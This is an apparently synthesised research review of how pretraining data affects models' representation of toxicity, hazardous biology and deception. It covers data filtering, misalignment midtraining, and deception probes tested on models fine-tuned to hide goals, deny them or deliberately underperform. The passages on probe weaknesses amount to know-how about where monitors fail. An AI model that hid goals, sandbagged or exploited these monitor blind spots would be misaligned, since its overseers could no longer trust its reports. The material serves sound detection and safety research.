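Developers choose the text for pretraining, so they largely determine how often a language model encounters a concept. They commonly filter out toxic and dangerous text so that the model is less likely to produce it. But if networks represent rare concepts poorly, filtering may also make it harder to detect toxicity or danger in the model's activations and to steer the model away from them.

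### Toxic text and entangled directions

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether training on more toxic text makes a model's toxicity easier to suppress. They started with a toy transformer trained on sequences from three sources, each cycling through the same four symbols in a different way. They counted each source's four sequences as features. The network had only four dimensions for these 12 features, so it had to use superposition.

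For each feature, they used probes to find a direction vᵢ of length 1. They defined the feature's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other feature:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j other than i.

Entanglement is 0 if a direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as another. It indicates how much steering one feature would disturb another. Opposite directions count as fully entangled, although Elhage and colleagues' networks could separate such pairs with a ReLU.

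Li and colleagues then made one source scarce and trained ten networks on each mixture. The scarce source's features were more entangled than those of the other sources, whose entanglement averaged about 0.8. The gap closed as they added more data from the scarce source. Even the common features were far from ideally spaced, since 12 evenly spread directions in four dimensions would have an entanglement of about 0.43.

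To test the idea in language models, they trained versions of OLMo-1B, which has about a billion parameters, on clean web text mixed with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive content. They kept the amount of clean text constant and raised the 4chan share of the data from 0 to 25 per cent in steps of 5 points, so the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens.

They then trained a toxicity probe on each of the model's 384 attention heads, using 8,960 labelled texts. Average accuracy was higher in the model trained with 25 per cent 4chan text than in the one trained with none. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the gain was 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points. This interval seems to reflect variation between heads, so it gives little idea of how much the gain would vary between training runs. The gain was small, but the model trained on 4chan also had more heads with especially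 high accuracy.

High-accuracy heads matter for steering, which shifts a model's activations along a chosen direction as it generates text. Li and colleagues steered the 30 most accurate heads away from toxicity at three strengths. An automated service rated the toxicity of the model's responses to two sets of prompts, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts, on a scale from 0 to 100. The table also gives the loss on ordinary web text, which shows how much steering harmed the model's general ability.

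| 4chan share | Steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 0% | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 0% | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| 0% | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the clean model. With steering, it was less toxic at every strength. However, medium and strong steering also raised its loss more than the clean model's, so comparing the models at similar losses is fairer. On ToxiGen, the model trained on 4chan still had a large advantage, because weak steering made it less toxic than strong steering made the clean model. On RealToxicityPrompts, the advantage nearly disappeared at higher strengths.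 Medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean model produced similar toxicity at similar losses.

Li and colleagues also found a benefit from 4chan text when they used direct preference optimisation instead of steering. This method trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Afterwards, toxicity on ToxiGen was 38.9 for the clean model and 27.5 for the one with 10 per cent 4chan text. Ordinary fine-tuning on example conversations produced a much smaller difference, 39.3 against 37.6. They also attacked strongly steered models with 200 prompts optimised to elicit harmful answers. The attacks succeeded 46 per cent of the time on the clean model and 38.5 per cent on the model with 4chan text, a gap of 15 prompts that could be due to chance.

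Toxicity after steering was lowest when 4chan made up 10 per cent of the data. It rose at higher shares but stayed below the clean model's. The probes' gain, however, appeared in the model with 25 per cent, so a clearer representation of toxicity cannot be the only thing that affects how easily a model can be steered. A model trained on a lot of 4chan text may also have a stronger tendency towards toxicity for steering to overcome.

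Li and colleagues did not measure entanglement in the OLMo models, so their explanation for the steering results rests on an analogy with the toy network. They also studied only small models and a single concept. But because they controlled the training data, their experiments are among the most direct evidence that changing a concept's frequency in pretraining changes how well a language model represents it.

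### Filtering out hazardous knowledge

The case for filtering is stronger when the aim is to keep a model from learning dangerous facts. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological hazards from the pretraining data and tested how easily an attacker could put the knowledge back into the model.

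The filter had two stages. The first was a fast search for documents containing at least two terms from a list of specialised words. It cleared about 92 per cent of pretraining documents without further checks. A small language model trained to classify text could then review the rest. Filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computation needed for training.

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. The stronger version of the filter skipped the second stage and removed every document that the word search flagged, about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. The weaker version used the classifier to keep harmless documents in the last 50 billion tokens. To keep the amount of training equal, they replaced the removed documents with other text.

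Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the standard multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, compared with an expected 25 per cent for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the alternatives. On that version, models trained on filtered data scored no better than chance, and filtering did not affect their general abilities.

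The team then retrained the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the hazardous subject. The filtered models resisted this retraining much better than models protected by post-training methods, which attackers can usually undo within a few hundred steps. Retraining on unrelated encyclopedia text did not restore the knowledge in the filtered models, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's activations when it processes text on the unwanted subject.

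The 10,000-step attack took only about 17 hours on two processors, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker able to run it could easily continue for longer. They argue that obtaining enough good text would be harder, since the dataset and tests they used had cost their creators over $200,000.

Filtering also did not stop the models from using hazardous information supplied in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of scientific papers, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Although they had not learned the facts, they could still extract answers from a technical passage, presumably using skills learned from other text. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model blocked this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the abstracts.

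O'Brien and colleagues tried replacing the true information they had filtered out with false information. They added documents with deliberately altered biology to the last stage of pretraining, but the filtered models' scores often rose instead of falling. The researchers suspect the documents made the models more familiar with the subject's vocabulary and so better at guessing. If so, even false text can strengthen a model's representation of a subject.

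### Removing tokens instead of documents

Filtering whole documents discards a lot of harmless text and misses dangerous sentences in otherwise safe documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. In models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, they tried to remove medical knowledge, a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping knowledge of biology.

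They compared loss masking with removal. In loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens, but its errors in predicting them do not change its weights. Removal also masks the loss, but it replaces each medical token with a placeholder so that the model never sees the original token.

Rathi and Radford labelled the tokens using a sparse autoencoder trained on another model, Gemma 2 9B. They selected 600 latents whose descriptions concerned medicine and marked tokens that strongly activated at least two of them, then extended the labels to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. Running this procedure on all the pretraining text would have taken too much compute, so they used the labels to train a small classifier. Sparse autoencoders suited this task because medicine is a common subject with many latents. Rathi and Radford note that the latents may not be varied enough for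 harder subjects, but they found that labels for whole sentences or documents worked almost as well for training the classifier.

The largest model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods became more effective as models grew. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored close to chance, but they did not do noticeably worse in subjects outside biology and medicine.

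When Rathi and Radford flipped token labels at random, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. Their remedy is to lower the classifier's threshold so that it removes nearly all the medical text, along with more harmless text. A large enough model can still learn most of what its developers want from the remaining text, although the most aggressive filters reduced performance on every subject.

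Whether this holds for the largest models depends on whether the number or the share of missed documents matters more. A filter that catches 98 per cent of a million hazardous documents misses 20,000. If the training set is ten times larger and has the same composition, the filter misses 200,000, although their share is unchanged. Rathi and Radford caution that very large models might learn a dangerous capability from the few examples a filter misses.

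### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a method that depends less on accurate labels. They let the model learn the unwanted subject, but try to confine what it learns to a small set of parameters that they can later delete. Their method treats three kinds of training text differently:

- Text labelled as the unwanted subject changes only the reserved parameters.
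- For some of the text labelled as harmless, the model runs with the reserved parameters set to zero, so that it learns to work without them.
- All other text, including any hazardous text that the classifier missed, trains the whole model in the ordinary way.

After training, the developers set the reserved parameters to zero permanently.

Shilov and colleagues tested this on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. Their largest model had 64 million parameters, and in each layer they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 other hidden units for Spanish. They left up to 40 per cent of the Spanish text unlabelled and measured how much of it leaked into the rest of the model. In one case, the model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the reserved parts were deleted, it predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary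 model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage is the ratio of the two numbers, about 0.007. It ranged from 0.005 to 0.02 in the largest model and was higher in smaller models. With data filtering, it would be 1, because the model learns fully from any text that the filter misses.

The method still works when some labels are missing because training reinforces the division between the reserved parameters and the rest. Once the reserved parameters have begun to specialise in Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text changes them much more than English text does. Gradient descent therefore stores new knowledge of the subject mostly in the parameters that already handle it.

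In a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues removed biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. At the same level of general performance, their model was worse at biology than models trained on filtered text. Retraining it to match the unfiltered model took 92 million tokens of biology text, compared with 13 million after a post-training unlearning method. A strict data filter was just as resistant to retraining, so the advantage of their method over filtering is that it removes more biology knowledge for the same general performance. Their method also slowed general learning by 5 to 6 per cent.

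These models are far smaller than those in commercial use, and the tests measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could do anything dangerous. Shilov and colleagues expect their method, like filtering, to be weak against an attacker who supplies the information in a prompt.

### Text about AI itself

Much of what people write about AI concerns machines that deceive their makers or escape their control. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes the concern that models trained on such text may learn to expect AI systems to behave badly, and then behave that way themselves. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested for this effect, known as self-fulfilling misalignment, by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models on different amounts of text about AI.

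Tice and colleagues wrote 4,174 questions with the help of a language model. Each described a situation and offered two actions, one of which was misaligned, meaning that it served the AI's own goals against the wishes of its developers or users. For example, an AI asked to design its successor could make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. For 2,671 of the questions, taken from articles and similar material, they also generated thousands of documents about AI systems in similar situations. They generated none for the other 1,503, taken from textbooks, to test whether any effect carried over to new situations. The added documents made up about 1 per cent of the training text.

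| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Many of the documents about well-behaved AI describe a system that considers a misaligned action and rejects it, so adding them made the idea of misalignment more common in the training data but also more often followed by rejection. The filtered model was trained on very little text about AI systems facing such choices.

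The difference persisted after post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time and the model with good examples 9 per cent. The model with added documents about misaligned AI now behaved better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that, as with toxicity, a model trained on more examples of an unwanted behaviour may be easier to train out of it. But timing also matters, because when they added such documents only late in training, the harmful effect persisted after post-training.

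These experiments show that text about AI can influence how a model answers, but not that it changes how precisely the model represents deception or misalignment. Tice and colleagues did not examine activations. The models may all represent a misaligned choice equally well and differ only in the probability they assign it. In the tests, models also only had to choose between two described actions, which is much easier than behaving well through a long task, and pretraining was too expensive to repeat.

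Later work on larger models has had mixed results. Most of it uses midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training in which developers train the model on selected documents. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) trained models on documents discussing the principles they were meant to follow. Depending on these documents, two models given identical later training could adopt different values. The method also substantially reduced misaligned behaviour in tests of models acting as agents.

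In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found that such effects can be fragile. They trained models with up to 110 billion parameters on documents about a fictional shipping business. Some documents described dispatchers who followed a charter of rules, and others described dispatchers who maximised profit. The models then learned the task from 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, a model trained on 190 million tokens about the charter followed it 90 per cent of the time.

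Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with cases in which the dispatcher chose profit over the charter. The model followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time, although in conversation it could still state the rules and endorsed them about as often as before. The 164 examples of behaviour outweighed a much larger amount of description. Tice and colleagues ran a different test, and their post-training did not include examples chosen to contradict the documents. Even so, the result from Baines and colleagues shows that a concept can be frequent in training, and available to the model, without controlling its behaviour.

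### Recognising a hazard without being able to produce it

How much filtering weakens recognition and control seems to depend on the subject of the removed text. Li and colleagues' results suggest that the loss is serious for toxicity, while the filtering experiments removed technical knowledge with little apparent loss.

In the conference version of *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) speculate that the difference comes from what the model needs to know. Toxicity is a propensity to behave in a certain way, and a model can be abusive without any precise knowledge. Removing toxic text therefore does little to prevent toxic output, but deprives the model of examples that would help it recognise toxicity. Dangerous technical work depends on precise facts that appear in only a small part of the training data, so removing that part does prevent the model from doing such work.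 This explanation fits their results and those of Li and colleagues.

To test recognition directly, Rathi and Radford trained linear probes to tell medical tokens from others. The probes did almost as well on filtered models as on unfiltered ones, and the small gap narrowed as models grew. But probes trained to distinguish text on neurology from text on infectious disease did clearly worse on the filtered models. In the terms used here, medicine was still detectable in the filtered models, but they did not represent it faithfully.

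They suggest this happens because a filtered model can separate familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. Medical terms stand out because the model has hardly trained on them. Land and Bartolo found a comparable pattern in unused tokens, which have similar directions in the output layer. Toxic language is different because most of the words in an insult also appear in clean text. To recognise toxicity, a model needs examples of how people combine and use those words.

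This crude distinction may also be all a model needs to learn to refuse. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models to decline medical questions and answer ordinary ones, and the results depended on how medical text had been filtered in pretraining. Models trained with token removal refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, but did not refuse ordinary questions notably more often. Those trained with loss masking refused medical questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

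A model can therefore recognize a subject without being able to produce accurate text about it, at least when the subject is broad. A plausible reason is that deciding whether a passage is about medicine takes one bit of information, far less than the many specific facts needed to give correct medical advice. A model can also learn what a subject is generally like from the harmless text around it. Circuit breaking provides some further evidence, since it requires a model to process hazardous text differently from other text, and it worked on O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models. However, it trains the model on examples of hazardous text, so it may have taught the distinction instead of relying on one that was already there.

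The separation is less useful for finer distinctions. It would be easy to use a filtered model to build a monitor that flags every question about biology, but that monitor would flag students and doctors along with attackers. Telling a dangerous request from a legitimate one on the same subject is more like telling neurology from infectious disease, which the filtered models did worse at. A signal based on unfamiliarity would also have trouble telling one removed subject from another, or from an obscure but harmless one.

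Developers who run a model on their own servers can avoid part of this problem by filtering the model that the public uses and having an unfiltered model check its conversations. Shilov and colleagues' method produces both versions in a single training run, since the model keeps its knowledge of the subject until the developers delete the reserved parameters. They propose giving the full version to trusted users. It might also work as a monitor, though they did not test this. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can switch off its monitor, so the loss of fine recognition matters less for these models and the case for filtering is stronger.

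None of these methods is easy to apply to deception. Developers can remove most text about a technical field, but lying appears throughout ordinary writing, and a model that knew nothing about it would understand people poorly. Deception is also a propensity, like toxicity, so if O'Brien and colleagues are right, removing examples would do little to prevent it and might make it harder to recognise. Tice and colleagues' results partly support this, because filtering out text about AI reduced misaligned choices much less than adding examples of AI systems that considered such choices and rejected them.

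## How well deception and hazardous content can be detected in a model's activations

Developers cannot remove lying from the training data, so they need a way to detect when a model lies. How hard this is should depend on what is rare in that data. Text about people who lie is common, and a language model can predict a swindler's next words more easily if it tracks what the swindler and the victim each believe, so it benefits from learning what a lie is.

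A model's own deception is a state the model is in while it produces text, and no training text labels that state. The sentence "I have no hidden goal" is the same whether or not the model that writes it has one. Because the state is not in the text, nobody can count how often it occurs in a collection of text.

Frequency theory makes a clear prediction only about lying as a topic. The topic is common in training text, so models should learn it early and represent it with little interference. The prediction for a model's own lies depends on whether the model represents itself as another speaker like those in its training text. If it does, the features it uses for lying characters would also cover its own lies, which should then be easy to detect in its activations. If its own lies need a separate feature, pretraining probably does little to produce one, because people wrote most of the text.

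Post-training can change this, because many of its methods train a model on its own answers. If nearly all of them are honest, the model's own deception stays rare. But reinforcement learning, which makes highly rated answers more likely, might reward some kind of deception thousands of times. Safety training might also make one kind of falsehood common, if the model learns to refuse dangerous requests by denying knowledge that it has. If detectability depends on frequency, a deception that the model has practised in training should be easier to detect than one it has hardly ever produced.

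### From instructed lies to other lies

Researchers often evaluate a deception probe by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen deceptive response a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. An AUROC well below 0.5 means the probe separates the two groups but tends to give honest responses the higher scores.

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a linear probe on a model's activations for simple factual statements, each presented once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest. They tested the probe on situations in which the model had a reason to deceive, such as to hide insider trading. The probe's AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999, according to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026).

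Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported that the probe caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive responses at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the figure fell to 73.2 per cent.

In training pairs like these, only the instruction differs, so the probe may learn to recognise the instruction instead of the lie. In a small example from *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on a model's lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers in science and history. But the lies all followed the same prompt template, which the probe may have recognised. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes. The design of the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) explained 70.6 per cent of the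 variance in their performance, much more than the layer or the training data did.

A model that deceives in ordinary use would usually do so without being told to. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared this kind of deception with instructed deception in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Each prompt gave the model a fact and a question about it. Some prompts told the model to deceive, while others only gave it an incentive to. A second language model judged which of the uninstructed answers were deceptive. A probe trained on uninstructed lies scored 0.999 on instructed ones. On uninstructed lies, the best probe trained on instructed lies scored 0.918, while a probe trained on uninstructed lies scored 0.981.

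The gap was much wider when the probes also had to distinguish invented facts from omitted ones. Probes trained on instructed lies correctly identified 16 per cent of uninstructed fabrications and 39 per cent of uninstructed omissions, while probes trained on uninstructed lies identified 93 and 77 per cent. The directions for the two settings had a cosine similarity of about 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. So this model represents uninstructed lies, but partly along a direction that probes trained on instructed lies do not capture.

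A detector described in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) did worse. It separated instructed lies from truthful answers almost perfectly, but flagged only 9 per cent of uninstructed lies from an 8-billion-parameter model and 2 per cent of those from a 70-billion-parameter model. Uninstructed lies made up 9 and 4 per cent of the deceptive responses in the two test sets. If the training data had a similar mix, the detector had few to learn from. The paper also describes the missed lies as subtle, so they may have been harder for any method to detect.

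Cooney and colleagues tested two probes on lies that models had learned through fine-tuning. One probe followed Goldowsky-Dill's design. The other, a follow-up probe, reads the activations at the model's yes or no answer after the model is asked whether it has just lied. Cooney and colleagues made 13 versions of two Qwen models, each fine-tuned to hide something, such as a belief that the user is a woman or a habit of deliberately doing badly at mathematics. The models wrote out their reasoning before they answered. The tests included only answers where this reasoning showed that the model believed what it then denied, because a model that states a falsehood it believes is not lying.

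Both probes did much worse on these lies than on prompted ones, but apparently for different reasons. When Cooney and colleagues prompted the models to keep the secret about the user's gender, the follow-up probe still worked well, so fine-tuning seems to have caused its decline. The other probe did little better than chance even on the prompted version, so it did not suit this kind of lie. The threshold also caused part of its decline, since its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75.

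Kretschmar and colleagues built *Liars' Bench* (2025) to test detectors on several kinds of lie, and earlier detectors often did little better than guessing on it. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) used four test sets from *Liars' Bench* with a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. In these sets, a model misleads a user about what it is, denies knowing the user's gender, gives an answer it believes to be wrong in a harmful context, or denies knowing how to do something hazardous.

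Moustafa and colleagues trained one probe on lies from outside the test sets and another on half of each test set. Both used the model's activations after the question "Was your last response deceptive?". The first probe had an average AUROC of 0.41 and the second had 0.93. The second score could overstate how well the probe detects deception, because a probe trained on part of a test set can also learn other differences between that set's deceptive and honest responses.

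Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, found a similar gap without probes. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models on half of their lie types to judge whether an answer was a lie, then tested them on the other half. Detection transferred mostly between lies that were similar on the surface. Training on false denials of one ability helped the models detect deliberately bad chess, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play.

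The table compares these results. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly passed as honest, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Work | Detector | Measure | Familiar or prompted lies | Other lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luikham | Probe trained on instructed lies | AUROC | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Cooney and colleagues | Probe of Goldowsky-Dill's design | Balanced accuracy | 0.85 | 0.52 |
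| Cooney and colleagues | Follow-up probe | Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Moustafa and colleagues | Probe after a follow-up question | AUROC | 0.93 | 0.41 |
| Hopkins and colleagues | Fine-tuned language model | AUROC | 0.95 | 0.70–0.75 |

### Lies that the words do not reveal

The best results so far come from a much larger and more varied training set. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) assembled 163,016 conversations, half of them containing a knowing falsehood, from 28 sources. The falsehoods were mostly statements that contradicted something earlier in the same conversation, so they could be labelled without guessing at a model's beliefs. The most flexible probes also used activations from many tokens and six layers at once, instead of a single position.

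They then tested the probes on falsehoods that nobody could identify from the text. Eight fine-tuned models, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues, had a hidden goal and denied it when asked. The probes had to distinguish a model's false denial of its own goal from its true denial of a goal it did not have. They scored between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of the models, 0.81 and 0.83 on two that concealed a belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 on one that deliberately did badly at mathematics. The median was 0.91, compared with 0.75 for both of Cooney and colleagues' probes on a similar set of models, so the activations evidently contained much of the information that those earlier probes missed.

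A probe could succeed at this task by detecting only that a question touches on something the model was fine-tuned on. Hollinsworth and colleagues could check for this with their eighth model, which they trained to steer business customers towards a fictional company but to behave normally with customers on a free plan. When the model denied this goal to business customers, the probe flagged 94 per cent of the denials, while wrongly flagging 2 per cent of true ones. When the model gave the same denial to free customers, the probe flagged only 2 per cent. Fine-tuning on the topic is therefore not enough to make the probe flag a response, although the scores for free customers were still somewhat raised.

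Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model in effect adopts a different persona for free customers, one that does not believe it has the goal. If so, an auditor who talks only to the harmless persona may find nothing. The mathematics model may be similar. The score for its denials rose from 0.63 to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of its deliberate mistakes, so it may not have been knowingly lying before that.

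A simpler method did about as well as the probes. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". The median AUROC was also 0.91. Information about truthfulness therefore affects the model's output, unlike some of the geometry researchers have found in how models represent numbers.

### What a high score may be measuring

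Several of these failures make sense if the probes had learned to detect something that usually accompanies lying. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested earlier probes on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. An answer counted as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant. This definition is broad, since a model in character may not intend to deceive.

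Most of the probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B when the false answers followed a character prompt and the true ones followed an ordinary prompt. But a probe can score well on that test just by detecting the prompt. When von Klinski and colleagues placed both kinds of answer after the character prompt, Goldowsky-Dill's probe fell from 0.86 to 0.44 and the follow-up probe fell from 0.90 to 0.33.

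To find out why, von Klinski and colleagues wrote questions where the true answer broke a formatting instruction and the false answer obeyed it. All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.5, and most scored below 0.2. The probes had apparently learned to treat obedience as a sign of truth, since truthful answers in most training data also follow instructions.

Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new linear probe on simple facts, including questions where the system prompt demanded the wrong answer. It scored 0.98 on both character tests. Its perfect score on the formatting test is less impressive, because they had chosen the training data to break that link. They expect to find more such links. On Gemma 4, the follow-up probe passed all their tests for misleading cues, yet scored only 0.17 when both answers followed the character prompt.

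*The Truth Was Never Gone* reports that truth probes trained on a mixture of conversations where the model complied and conversations where it was deceptive scored 1.000, even on a model that had learned through rewards to answer falsely. Probes trained only on the compliant conversations scored near zero on deceptive ones at the same layer, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the model has stopped representing the truth.

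Probes for hazardous content also respond too strongly to particular words. Maruyama, Pace and colleagues (*harmfulness directions in olmo 1*) tracked seven categories of harmful request, such as violence and financial crime, across 39 checkpoints of the language model Olmo 3 7B. For each category, they computed a direction by subtracting the average activations for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones, then tested it on new requests from the same collections.

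The AUROC was close to its maximum at the first checkpoints, when the network's weights were still random or nearly random. Such a network cannot have learned what violence is, but it gives different words different activations. Harmful and harmless requests contain different words, so a direction can separate them. When Maruyama and colleagues had the test requests reworded, the scores for some categories at early checkpoints fell from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8. The scores for violence and privacy stayed near the maximum.

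The random network scored close to chance only on a stricter test, which compared harmful requests with harmless versions that kept the same sentence structure. The model's scores on this test rose roughly as expected during training, so it does learn to represent harmfulness, but the easier test could not have shown this. Probes that have learned cues such as sentence structure may fail on new material. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that probes for malicious requests were over 98 per cent accurate on data like their training data, but that their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on other data.

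Legitimate experts use the same terms as attackers when discussing biological or chemical hazards, which can cause probes for harmful intent to raise false alarms. He, Sel and colleagues (2026) report in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* that false alarms persisted even after developers had added plenty of harmless technical text to a probe's training data. They attribute this to the way such probes combine evidence, which lets a few high-scoring tokens decide the result.

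The new probe averages the scores of the eight highest-scoring stretches of 16 tokens, and its training penalises isolated peaks in harmless conversations. In one comparison, the existing method already had an AUROC of 0.974, and the new probe removed 31 per cent of the remaining error. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, it raised the share of harmful conversations caught by about 36 per cent. A method with an AUROC close to 1 can therefore still improve a lot at the low false-alarm rates that matter in practice.

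In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced which parts of a small Gemma model raise a probe's score. For a toxicity probe, two features in the first layer carried most of the signal. One responded to insults about a person's intelligence or sanity, and the other to strong swearing and slurs. The training data paired toxic text with harmless text to discourage reliance on keywords.

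A probe for truthfulness depended on features in the middle of the network, which suggests a more elaborate computation. But one of its strongest features responded to the names of cities and countries, because the training data included false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". The tracing relies on a second network that approximates the model, so it may miss features. Slurs are part of what makes a sentence toxic, so a probe that responds to them is partly right, but it is likely to miss cruelty expressed in polite words.

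### Rare events and false alarms

Even with a good representation and well-chosen training data, most of a probe's alarms can be false if deception is rare. Suppose a probe catches 99 per cent of deceptive responses and raises false alarms on 1 per cent of honest ones. If 1 response in 10,000 is deceptive, a million responses include 100 deceptive ones. The probe flags 99 of these and also 9,999 honest responses, so only about 1 alarm in 100 is correct.

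| Share of responses that are deceptive | Lies caught | False-alarm rate | Correct alarms per million | False alarms per million | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 1% | 100 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 0.01% | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 1% | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |

The share of alarms that are correct depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate. Even if a detector catches every lie, its false-alarm rate must be about as low as the rate of deception for half its alarms to be correct.

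AUROC is a poor guide to whether a detector can achieve this. In simulated office and computing tasks where some models were secretly pursuing a second task, Hollinsworth and colleagues' best probe had an AUROC of 0.987. If the scores of honest and deceptive responses followed normal distributions with the same spread, such a probe would catch 79 per cent of deceptive responses at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, but only 28 per cent at a rate of 0.01 per cent. At the lower rate, about 1 alarm in 5 would be correct. Measuring a rate this low also takes a lot of data, since 100,000 honest responses would produce only about ten false alarms.

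Running a second detector on flagged responses can remove false alarms. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, about half the responses that both flagged would be deceptive. But if both detectors reacted to technical vocabulary, they would make many of the same mistakes, and the second would remove few false alarms.

Rarity also leaves few spontaneous lies to train a detector on, so researchers instruct, pressure or fine-tune models to lie. The detector is then trained on lies that differ from the ones it has to catch. A probe for an uncommon event can therefore perform poorly even if the model represents the event well.

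### What better data, better probes and larger models can improve

Better training data helps most when the model represents the concept but the probe has learned something else. Von Klinski and colleagues' results show this, because their new probe read the same model as the ones that failed. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that performance on the simulated tasks was still rising when they used their full training set.

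Varied training data alone is a less reliable way to improve a probe. When Cooney and colleagues trained Goldowsky-Dill's probe design on more varied data, its median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Moustafa and colleagues found that a mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations was not the best training set for any of their tests. By contrast, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a probe trained on every type of true and false statement in the study did as well as the best probe for each type. A possible explanation is that a probe needs training examples similar to those it will be used on, or examples in which lying is not correlated with an obvious cue.

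A better probe helps when the evidence is spread over many tokens or layers. On Kimi K3, a very large model, Hollinsworth and colleagues' linear probes scored 0.89 on the simulated tasks and their more flexible probes scored 0.98. On the other larger models, all the probe designs scored within 0.05 of one another. Moustafa and colleagues found no consistent gain from using more complex probes or sparse autoencoder latents.

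A larger model may help if the representation is poor. Cooney and colleagues tested 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters and found that all their detectors tended to work better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. This comparison covered only prompted lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues also found that every probe did far worse on the smallest model of each family.

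None of these improvements changes how often deception occurs. They can make the alarms more useful only by lowering the false-alarm rate.

### Low frequency or the wrong training set

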